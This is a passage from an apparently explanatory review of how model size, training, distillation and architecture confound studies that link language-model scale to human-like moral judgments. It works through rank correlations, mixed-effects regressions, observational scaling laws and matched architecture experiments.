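Doubling the parameters improved scores on three of these tests and slightly lowered them on the science questions. The update improved scores on all four, and put the 4-billion-parameter model ahead of the original 8-billion one. If an emotion study had compared the updated 4B model with the original 8B, it could have found that the smaller model was steadier, and it would have been wrong to attribute that to size.

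Distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), makes the sizes in a family less independent of one another. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher has already generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The Qwen Team used both for its smaller models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the results were much better than those of reinforcement learning and took less compute.

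A small model trained to imitate a larger one may pick up its moral judgments along with its skill at mathematics. The two might then give similar ratings because of this training, and a researcher could mistake the similarity for evidence that size doesn't matter. The imitation might also be imperfect in ways that depend on size. To isolate the effect of size, the developer would have to train the small model without using the large one.

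### Total or active parameters

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in total or active parameters. Qwen gives 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters for its larger model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active for the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. These two models are the smallest in the study by active parameters.

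The next table ranks the five open-weight models from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The two 8-billion-parameter models tie, so each gets the average of the two ranks they share. For negative emotions, the ranking uses the absolute value of the mean shift.

| Model | Total / active (billions) | Rank by total | Rank by active | Rank by positive shift | Rank by negative shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
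| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 / 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 / 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 / 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 30.5 / 3.3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 / 70 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. To calculate it, subtract the middle rank, 3, from every rank, multiply each model's two results together, and add up the products. For total parameters and positive shifts this gives

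(−1.5 × 1) + (−1.5 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (1 × −1) + (2 × −2) = −9.5.

Dividing by √(9.5 × 10), which adjusts for the spread of the two sets of ranks, gives about −0.97. Models with more total parameters therefore shift less, in almost perfect order. The same calculation with active parameters gives −0.05, which is essentially no relationship.

For negative emotions, the correlation is −0.56 with total parameters and +0.56 with active ones, so the conclusion reverses depending on which count defines model size. Flip rates show a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.72 for positive emotions and −0.87 for negative ones using total parameters, against +0.21 and +0.36 using active parameters. Leaving out relief and remorse changes little. The correlations for positive shifts become −0.89 and −0.16, and those for negative shifts stay the same.

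Across all five models, the mean shift for positive emotions shows no trend with active parameters, but only because of Llama-3.3-70B. Among the other four, the shift rises from 0.64 at 3.3 billion active parameters to 0.92 and 1.21 at 8 billion.

Five models can only illustrate how much the answer depends on how size is defined. If all orderings were equally likely, a correlation of −0.97 or lower would arise in 2 cases out of 120. But this calculation treats the models as independent, and four of them come in pairs from the same developers. The figures also don't show that active parameters are the better measure. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* provides some evidence against using them alone, since Qwen's mixture-of-experts base models performed about as well as dense ones with five times as many active parameters. By that rule of thumb, Qwen3-30B-A3B would match a dense model of about 16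 billion parameters, larger than Qwen3-8B but well below 30 billion. The rule describes general benchmarks, and nobody has shown that it holds for moral ratings.

### The divergence analysis

Saim and Jiang also compared the models' full distributions of shifts, under a heading that refers to "Architectural Influences". They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if one model always shifts up a point and another does so half the time and otherwise doesn't shift, their divergence is about 0.31.

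The average divergence over all pairs of models was 0.32 for positive emotions and 0.41 for negative ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B had a divergence of about 0.25 for both, which Saim and Jiang take as a sign that models of similar scale behave alike. But both are also dense Transformers, so a shared architecture would explain the similarity just as well. The two models are also not very similar, since Qwen-3-8B's mean shift under negative emotions is more than twice that of Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis shows that the models differ more from one another under negative emotions, but it does not show that architecture is the reason.

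### Series built for comparing sizes

Some researchers have trained model families so that others can study the effects of size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained all eight on about 300 billion tokens from the same public collection of English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model. They also trained a second copy of the series on the same text with near-duplicates removed.

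Each Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain why two sizes behave differently. However, the models differ in more than size. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The number of layers doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest had over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. Biderman and colleagues prioritised consistency across sizes over the best settings for each, for instance by training the small models with much larger batches than usual.

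Public training data also lets researchers hold size fixed and change the text. Biderman and colleagues made most of the pronouns feminine in the last 7% or 21% of the training data and retrained models on it, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. A researcher could edit moral text in the same way, for example by removing discussions of the Moral Machine, to test whether larger models score closer to humans because they have memorised its results.

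With only one training run at each size, we can't tell how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with new random seeds. A seed determines the model's starting weights and how the training text is arranged into batches. Together with the existing runs, this gave ten runs for each size.

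Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. The larger models did better whatever the seed, except on tests so hard that models of every size scored near chance. Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers in which the prediction loss rose suddenly during training and accuracy was lower. Anyone who had trained only one of those two would have underestimated what a model of that size can do.

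Individual answers varied much more between runs than averages did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and found a value of about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four options and evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs of the same size choose the same option only about 62% of the time. If moral verdicts behave similarly, a difference between two models on a handful of dilemmas may have nothing to do with size, while an average over thousands of situations is more reliable.

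Scores on the gender bias tests, which come closest of these tests to measuring something moral, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to small, poorly made benchmarks than to real differences in bias. Either way, a researcher who compared two sizes with one run each could mistake the variation for an effect of scale.

It is uncertain how far such results extend to larger models. In the PolyPythias, measures of how the models represent linguistic information followed very similar paths during training at every size, with average correlations between sizes of 0.94 to 0.99, which suggests that small models can be informative about larger ones. But Biderman and colleagues found that, from about 65,000 training steps onwards, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more became more accurate on tasks whose key terms were common in the training text. This effect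 was largely absent in smaller models, so it would not have appeared in experiments that stopped at 410 million parameters.

The Pythia models were also trained very differently from current products. They are base models without post-training, so researchers would have to compare output probabilities instead of asking for ratings. Although Pythia-12B has more parameters than Qwen3-8B, it was trained with only about an eightieth of the compute, because Qwen3-8B was trained on 120 times as many tokens.

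The fully open OLMo models are closer to commercial ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The developers released both base and instruction-tuned versions. A researcher could measure the effect of emotional wording on the base models at all three sizes and again after instruction tuning. If size mattered only after tuning, post-training would be the first place to look for the cause. The researcher would first need to check whether the models favour one label regardless of content, since two post-trained OLMo models were earlier found to answer "Case 2" nearly always.

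The next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), has base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger outperforms Apertus 70B, a fully open model from another developer, on general benchmarks. Two or three sizes can show whether a behaviour changes with scale in this family, but not whether the change is steady or levels off. The largest Olmo 3 has only about a thirtieth of the total parameters of Mistral Large 4, and commercial developers post-train their products on their own data and instructions. Applying a trend from OLMo to a product of that size means extending it well past the largest model tested and assuming that the product's post-training hasn't changed the behaviour.

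## Fitting one size trend across many families

Most model families come in only a few sizes, so researchers often pool many families and fit one trend to them. That trend can run in the opposite direction to the trend within every family. Suppose two developers have each released two models, and a researcher scores all four on a test where higher is better.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
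| --- | --- | --- |
| Family A, smaller | 7 | 40 |
| Family A, larger | 13 | 38 |
| Family B, smaller | 30 | 60 |
| Family B, larger | 70 | 58 |

In both families the larger model scores two points lower. But a straight line fitted to all four scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 23 points for each tenfold increase in size, because family B's models are bigger and score 20 points higher than family A's. Family B may have had better data or more post-training. Neither family's scores support using the line to predict that enlarging the 13B model would raise its score.

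Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it in 1972 after Edward Simpson's 1951 notes.

Researchers accept the risk because pooling gives them more models and a wider range of sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that open families usually have three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions from one family. Llama 3.1 runs from 8 to 405 billion parameters, a factor of about 50. The models in Takemoto's 2026 study run from 0.27 to 1,000 billion, a factor of 3,700. A weak trend is hard to detect without that wider range, since a small change per tenfold increase is easily lost among the ordinary differences between versions. The drawback is that other differences between developers can also affect the trend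 if they correlate with size.

### A trend line that allows for families

To limit this problem, Takemoto used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression in which each family can have its own line. For language model i in family j, his fullest version is

log₁₀ D_ij = (β₀ + u_j) + (β₁ + v_j) log₁₀ S_ij + β₂T_ij + β₃R_ij + β₄R_ij log₁₀ S_ij + ε_ij

D is the AMCE distance from the human average. S is the parameter count in billions, T is the release date in years, and R is 1 for models that reason at length before answering and 0 for the rest.

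- u_j absorbs whatever moves all of a family's models closer to people, or further away, by the same proportion at every size. Shared training data could do this.
- v_j absorbs a family's departure from the common size trend. A developer who trains small models to imitate large ones might have a flatter line than others.
- β₂ absorbs steady change over time that affects all developers alike.
- β₃ absorbs the effect of reasoning, and β₄ lets that effect grow or shrink with size.
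- ε_ij is everything left over, including differences between two versions of the same size.

The size trend is β₁. The regression assumes that u_j and v_j follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero and pulls its estimates of them towards zero, more strongly when the families look alike. This stops a family with few models from getting an extreme line, but it also lets differences between families affect β₁. In the four-model example, the common slope is −6 points per tenfold increase in size when the two intercepts are estimated freely, and the pooled +23 when they are pulled all the way to zero. A regression with random intercepts gives a slope between these two values. Adding each family's average size as a separate predictor would make β₁ reflect only differences within families.

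### The trend in 75 configurations

Takemoto's 75 configurations include several sizes from one family, successive versions such as DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2, and the same model with its thinking mode on and off, so they are not 75 separately trained models. Most are open-weight. He used published size estimates for GPT and Claude, whose sizes are undisclosed. He tested standard models on 10,000 scenarios each and reasoning models on the first 5,000 of these, because reasoning models take longer to answer.

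With families ignored, the fitted trend is

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. Since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79, a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human average. Halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. The R² is 0.50, so size accounts for half the variation in log distance. Even in the fullest regression, a typical model lies about 20% above or below its predicted distance, which is as much as a tenfold change in size is worth.

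Takemoto calls the relationship a power law because this curve fitted better than three others. The next best, in which distance falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, had an R² of 0.47. This isn't strictly comparable with the power law's R², which describes the fit to log distance rather than to distance itself. The data show a gradual decline on a logarithmic scale, but they aren't enough to determine its exact shape.

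In the regression with size as the only predictor, the expected distance falls to 1.06, the score for random answers, at about 16 billion parameters, and to 0.7 at one trillion. On a logarithmic scale, 16 billion is the middle of the range, and the average model does worse than random throughout the lower half. The label habits described earlier could therefore account for part of the improvement there. A trend fitted only to models above 16 billion parameters would better test whether larger models have more human-like preferences.

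Takemoto then added the controls one at a time. Release date didn't improve the fit (p = 0.76), but reasoning did (p = 0.007), and so did the interaction between reasoning and size (p = 0.025). The coefficients in the full regression are −0.120 for size, −0.156 for reasoning and +0.057 for the interaction. For standard models, the slope of −0.120 means 24% less distance per tenfold increase in size. For reasoning models, the slope is −0.120 + 0.057 = −0.063, or about 14% less.

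The interaction also means that reasoning helps small models most. At one billion parameters, reasoning models are about 30% closer to people than standard ones. The advantage falls to 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and by these coefficients it would vanish at around 550 billion. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what reasoning provides. Alternatively, reasoning may help small models keep track of the two cases and answer with the right label, which larger models can do without it.

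### Testing the controls

The regression uses five family groups. Four are actual model families (DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), but the fifth, "Other", combines unrelated models, so Mistral's open models share an intercept with GPT and Claude. If the closed models in this group are both larger and more heavily post-trained than the open ones, the regression has no term to account for the difference, and a reversal like the one in the four-model example could occur within the group.

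Five groups are also too few to show how much families differ. The regression puts the standard deviation of the family intercepts at 0.019, or about 4% in distance, and Takemoto describes the variation between families as modest. But even if he could observe the five intercepts directly, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to almost 3 times the estimate. A small estimate also makes the regression pull the family intercepts strongly towards zero, which leaves β₁ close to the pooled slope that the regression was supposed to correct.

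The regression also gives a correlation of −1.00 between the families' intercepts and slopes. Taken literally, this means that a family's intercept determines its slope exactly, and that all five lines cross at a single size of about 13 billion parameters. There is no reason to expect this. *Test Fitted Model for (Near) Singularity*, from the documentation for lme4, the software Takemoto used, calls such a result a singular fit, meaning that the program has estimated some dimension of the variation as exactly zero.

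In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) treat a correlation of ±1 as a sign that the regression is too complex for the data. They recommend refitting it without the correlation and then dropping any random effects that the data don't support. A singular fit doesn't necessarily invalidate the main coefficients. When Bates and colleagues simplified an overcomplicated analysis of a language experiment with 56 participants, their conclusions about the experimental effects stayed the same. Takemoto's size coefficient might well hold up if his regression were simplified in the same way. His estimate of how families differ is much less reliable, and so is the claim that the regression has controlled for those differences.

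#### Release date

Takemoto used release date as a stand-in for improvements in training. He acknowledges that 95% of his models date from 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for gradual change to show. In the full regression, newer models were slightly further from people at a given size. The 95% interval ran from about 3% closer to 20% further away per year.

That interval leaves little room for a steady yearly improvement over this short period. Training may still matter a lot, because updates can have large effects in opposite directions. An earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), gives several examples among models of similar size. Llama's distance fell from 1.1 in version 2, with 7 billion parameters, to 0.8 in version 3, with 8 billion. It then doubled to 1.6 in version 3.1, still with 8 billion. Google's 2-billion-parameter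 Gemma went from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. Under the 2026 trend, size would have to change a thousandfold to match the effect of the single update from Llama 3 to 3.1. A coefficient for release date averages such jumps, so it can be close to zero even when they are large.

#### Related models

Successive versions of a model often share data and methods, and two thinking modes of one model share all their weights. If one version or mode is unusually close to people for its size, the others probably are too. If three versions of the same size have residuals that correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much information on the average distance at that size as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15 independent models.

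*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that related models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised the figure by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6.

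Family intercepts capture only part of this. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that when linguists compare languages, one random intercept per family treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Takemoto's regression likewise treats the two thinking modes of one Qwen model as no more alike than any other two Qwen models. Adding an intercept for each set of weights would help, as would averaging the variants of a model before fitting the trend.

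Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across developers. Takemoto observes that larger models cluster more tightly around the trend and takes this as a sign that their moral judgment is more reliable, but the clustering could also come from developers of large models using similar data and methods.

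### A negative slope in every family

Takemoto says that isolating the causal effect of scale would require controlled experiments, which are impractical with models as large as today's. His main defence of the trend is that the slope is negative in each of the five groups of 8 to 19 models. This answers the four-model example well, where the slope within each family has the opposite sign to the pooled slope. If the sign of each slope were a coin toss, all five would be negative only one time in 32.

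The regression also gives some evidence that the size trend is not due to chance. Because the slope can vary by family, the software estimates only 5.9 degrees of freedom for the size coefficient, roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence behind it, compared with 40 to 58 for the other terms. The coefficient is still more than seven times its standard error. The 95% interval is about 17% to 31% less distance per tenfold increase in size, although the singular fit makes this interval less trustworthy than it looks.

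The five negative slopes are weaker evidence that size is the cause, because small models from any developer may favour one answer label, which alone would produce a negative slope in every family. There is a hint of this in the earlier study, where the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.2 leaned towards sparing pets over people and men over women. A habit of answering "Case 1" would push the results in the same direction in these scenarios.

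A family's slope can also depend on which versions are in it. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the distance from 0.8 to 0.7 in Llama 3, but from 1.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3.1. The second slope is much steeper, almost entirely because the two 8B models differ. A single line fitted to both versions averages the two slopes.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models acting as agents repeat a call they have just seen fail, reports a pooled trend more cautiously. It bases its claim about scale on comparisons within families and treats the pooled line as a description. That line (R² = 0.64) predicted that the effect would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but the predicted point moved between 20 and 79 billion when the researchers left out one model at a time. A similar check that left out one family at a time would make Takemoto's trend easier to judge.

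### From closed models to "the primary factor"

The earlier study tested 52 models, 23 of them open-weight and the rest from the closed GPT, Claude, Gemini and PaLM lines. The closed models' judgments were closer to people's, with a median distance of 0.9 against 1.2 for the open models (p = 0.011). But open models above 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9 and did not differ significantly from the closed models (p = 0.92). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto concluded that model size, rather than whether a model is open or closed, is "the primary factor" in agreement with human judgments.

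The argument is partly sound, because the large open models show that a model can come this close to the human average without being closed. The p-value of 0.92 is weaker evidence, because the test only failed to detect a difference, and one of the groups was small. About nine open models have published sizes above 10 billion parameters. Three of them are successive versions of the 70B Llama, and two more are the 27B Gemma and a model derived from it.

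The larger gap is that the size analysis excludes the closed models, because their parameter counts are secret. Across the open models, size and distance had a rank correlation of −0.54, and the paper describes the closed models' short distances as consistent with that trend. As with the closed models in Saim and Jiang's study, this assumes that the models are large, and post-training could explain the short distances instead.

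Closed product lines often come in tiers, which give a rough check on the size trend if the cheaper tiers are smaller, as most people assume. The results are mixed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.7, closer to people than the rest of the GPT-4o and o1 group, which scored 0.9 to 1.0. Claude 3 Haiku, the lightest model of its generation, was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, which both scored 1.2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash models, however, were further from people than the Pro models. If size were the main influence on closed systems as well, the smaller tiers should usually have been further from people.

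Takemoto's 2026 study includes GPT and Claude in the size trend by using estimates of their sizes. This makes up for the missing sizes only if the estimates are good. Rerunning the analysis without the closed models would show how much the result depends on them.

### Capability in place of size

Ruan and colleagues pool model families without assuming that a given size or amount of compute has the same effect in each. They start from the usual scaling law, in which log error falls linearly as log training compute rises within a family, and note that the line differs between families. They then propose that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so family should no longer matter when two models have the same capabilities.

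Their approach, which they call observational scaling laws, has three equations. Let q_m be a short list of numbers that describes what model m can do. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

B_im ≈ g_i · q_m

q_m ≈ a_f log C_m + b_f

logit(E_m) ≈ w · q_m + k

In the first equation, a model's results B on ordinary benchmarks all depend on the same few capabilities, with weights g_i for benchmark i. The second equation, the only one that depends on the model family, relates those capabilities to training compute C, with a slope a_f and a starting level b_f for each family f. The third predicts the error rate E on a new task from the capabilities. The logit, ln(E / (1 − E)), turns a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value.

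For example, suppose capability is a single number q, with q = log₁₀ C − 22 in family A and q = log₁₀ C − 21 in family B. A model from A trained with 10²⁴ operations and a model from B trained with 10²³ both have q = 2, so the third equation gives them the same expected error. They would be at the same point on a plot of error against capability, but a factor of ten apart on a plot of error against compute, which would make the relationship look noisy.

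The researchers identified the capabilities using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Across 77 base models from 21 families, three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first accounted for nearly 80% and is close to an average of all the benchmark scores. Within each family, it rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9).

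They then fitted the third equation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7B Llama 2, and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. On tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, predictions based on capabilities were much more accurate than those based on training compute. The researchers published their formulas in advance and later checked them on 20 newer models. Since q comes from benchmark scores, the method works for closed systems whose compute is secret. The researchers predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tests using only weaker models.

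The same approach could be applied to moral judgment by replacing the size of each of Takemoto's models with its measured capability. If the distances followed capability more closely than parameter count, some of the unexplained half of the variation would be due to differences in efficiency between families. The test would not need many models, since Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47.

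AMCE distance isn't an error rate between 0 and 1, so the third equation would need a different form. A developer can also change a model's moral answers in post-training without changing its scores in mathematics or coding, so two models with equal capabilities could still make very different moral judgements. The resulting trend would support a claim about capability, not size.

### How much data, design and developer add

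Other researchers have kept size in the regression and measured how much further information improves the predictions. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* with 92 open base models of 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one program to predict benchmark scores from parameter count and training tokens alone, and another that could also use details of the training data and the network's design. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points on five benchmarks. The first column of errors is for always guessing the median score.

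| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a passage's last word (Lambada) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 5 examples given) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Across the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28% compared with size and tokens alone. Most of the influential features described the data, such as its share of computer code, while design choices unrelated to size had small effects. Size and tokens removed about two thirds of the error on general knowledge but only about a quarter on TruthfulQA, where performance first fell and then rose with scale. Moral judgment isn't among the benchmarks, so nobody knows which of these it resembles.

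Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings about data by training new 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text, and the results largely agreed with the regression. They still call their main analysis observational, and it excludes mixture-of-experts and post-trained models, which include most of the systems in the moral judgment studies.

The developer's identity is the main interest of Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

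logit(y) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

where y is the score, C is training compute, δ_t is a separate level for each of three release periods, and ν_j is a separate level for each of ten major developers and for groups of smaller ones. Unlike Takemoto's family terms, these levels are free, so the regression doesn't pull them towards zero.

Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues convert a developer's advantage into compute by dividing the developer's level by the compute coefficient. Microsoft's level is 1.407 and the coefficient is 0.789, so its models performed as if they had been trained with 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 60, times as much compute as a small developer's. Models from the same developer varied almost as much. After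 allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A developer label, like Takemoto's family label, therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Scale mattered more for the best models, where compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. But the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and any variable explains more of the differences when it varies that much. Compute would explain much less of the difference among closed systems of similar size released in the same year. Its effect was also weaker among large models. For major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the logit of the score by 1.10 in the half of the models with less compute and by 0.47 in the half with more. If moral judgment behaves similarly, a slope estimated mainly from small models will overstate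 the effect of extra size on the largest ones.

For 16 large proprietary models, the researchers had to use outside estimates of size and training data. They repeated the analysis without these models and found the same general pattern. Takemoto's trend still needs this check. The estimates for individual closed developers remain very uncertain. OpenAI's level is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so by the same conversion its models could have been anywhere from a fifth to about 500 times as efficient as a small developer's.

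## Separating architecture from the rest of a model's design

If each model family uses only one architecture, adding a term for architecture to a regression like Takemoto's won't show whether mixture-of-experts models judge differently from dense ones, because the effect of architecture can't be separated from the effect of family.

### Why more prompts don't help

Suppose a researcher scores four model families on a moral test, two of them dense and two mixture-of-experts (MoE). For a regression, she gives each category a column, with a 1 for the models that belong to it and a 0 for the rest.

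| Family | Average score | A | B | C | D | MoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (dense) | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (dense) | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (MoE) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D (MoE) | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The MoE column is the sum of the columns for C and D, which statisticians call perfect collinearity. The regression predicts each score as a family effect, plus an architecture effect δ if the model is a mixture of experts. With δ = 0, family effects of 50, 54, 60 and 64 fit the scores exactly. With δ = 10, 50, 54, 50 and 54 fit equally well, and δ = −20 also works if C and D have family effects of 80 and 84. Another million prompts would make the four averages more precise, but the regression would still have five unknowns and only four averages to estimate them from.

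The software will estimate the effect of architecture if the family effects are random, as they are in Takemoto's regression. The regression then attributes the whole gap between the dense average of 52 and the MoE average of 62 to architecture, on the assumption that family effects have the same average whatever the architecture. This comparison has a sample size of four families, however many prompts each model answered, and a t-test on the four averages gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −2 to 22 points. The assumption is also doubtful, because developers of MoE models may have newer data or more compute.

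Now suppose that developer C also trains a dense model with the same data and recipe, and it scores 58. This adds a row with a 1 under C and a 0 under MoE, so the MoE column is no longer the sum of the other two. The architecture effect is 60 − 58 = 2 points. If it is the same for developer D, the other 8 points of the gap come from differences between developers.

Few commercial model families include models that differ only in architecture. The dense and mixture-of-experts models in Mistral 3 also differ in size, as do the two Qwen models in Saim and Jiang's divergence analysis.

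### Early controlled experiments

Researchers who want to measure an architecture effect therefore have to train the models themselves. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications of the Transformer in a single codebase with a single training recipe. The baseline was T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between random seeds. The paper suggests that a modification may help only in the setting where its inventors tried it, or may rely on details of their code. If so, some published architecture effects were partly due to the implementation.

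*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer modifications. Every model trained on the same English text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and optimizer recipe. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications passed a significance test that corrects for trying so many at once. Without that correction, about one of 20 useless modifications would pass by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

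The researchers then tried ten of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, and one of the two that had succeeded earlier could not complete training. All three runs, each with a different seed, failed numerically between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Variance grew in the same pattern before each failure, which suggests that the design was the cause rather than chance. The result at 1.2 billion parameters would have been a poor guide to how this modification behaved in a model less than three times larger.

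### A matched pair at 7 billion parameters

Recent experiments have made a bigger change by replacing most of a model's attention layers with recurrent layers, which, like state-space layers, carry a running summary of the text. Models that mix the two kinds of layer are called hybrids. Waleffe and colleagues reported in 2024 that hybrids could outperform Transformers with the same pretraining budget, but there were few controlled comparisons at large scale.

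In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of Olmo 3 7B, a fully open Transformer, and replaced three of every four layers with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which looks back only over a limited stretch of text. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

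Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6). After mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, it was slightly ahead in code as well (32.9 against 32.1).

The match was close but not perfect. For the hybrid's mid-training, the developers doubled the batch size, filtered the data lightly and merged two runs. They also changed how they adapted the model to long texts, which greatly affected one of their main results. With the new method, the hybrid scored 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of handling long texts. With the method used for Olmo 3, it led by 6.0 points (76.9 against 70.9). The comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with the new method, which might have raised the Transformer's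 score too.

### Architecture effects at different scales

For a more controlled comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models in seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They kept the data, optimizer settings and evaluation the same and changed only the architecture. For five of the sizes, the table shows the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the correct text in mathematics, code and question answering, so lower is better. In both hybrids, one layer in four is an attention layer. The other three are Gated DeltaNet layers in one hybrid and Mamba2 layers, a type of state-space layer, in the other.

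| Architecture | 60M | 190M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.921 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The Mamba2 hybrid beat the Transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion. Researchers who stopped at 760 million would have concluded that the hybrid design helps, and the result at 1 billion would have contradicted them. The reversal could be partly chance, since each architecture was trained only once at each size and the gap at 1 billion is only 0.016. However, a model made entirely of Mamba2 layers was also level with the Transformer at 760 million (0.750 against 0.747) but well behind it at 1 billion (0.718 against 0.682).

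The Gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead throughout, but its lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.013. Whether its advantage really declines with scale depends on how one measures it. Merrill and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each architecture's prediction loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, while A and B set how much loss a shortage of parameters or data adds. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. The data show no clear difference in E or A. If these were exactly equal, the Transformer would need

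(94.9 / 83.7)^(1 / 0.22) ≈ 1.77

times as many tokens to reach the same loss, whatever its size. Architecture and scale would then be separable, and a saving measured on a small model would apply to a large one.

In a second version of the fit, which lets the exponents differ between architectures, the saving grows with size, from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. But the uncertainty intervals for its coefficients are wide and mostly overlap, so we can't tell from these runs whether the saving grows or stays the same.

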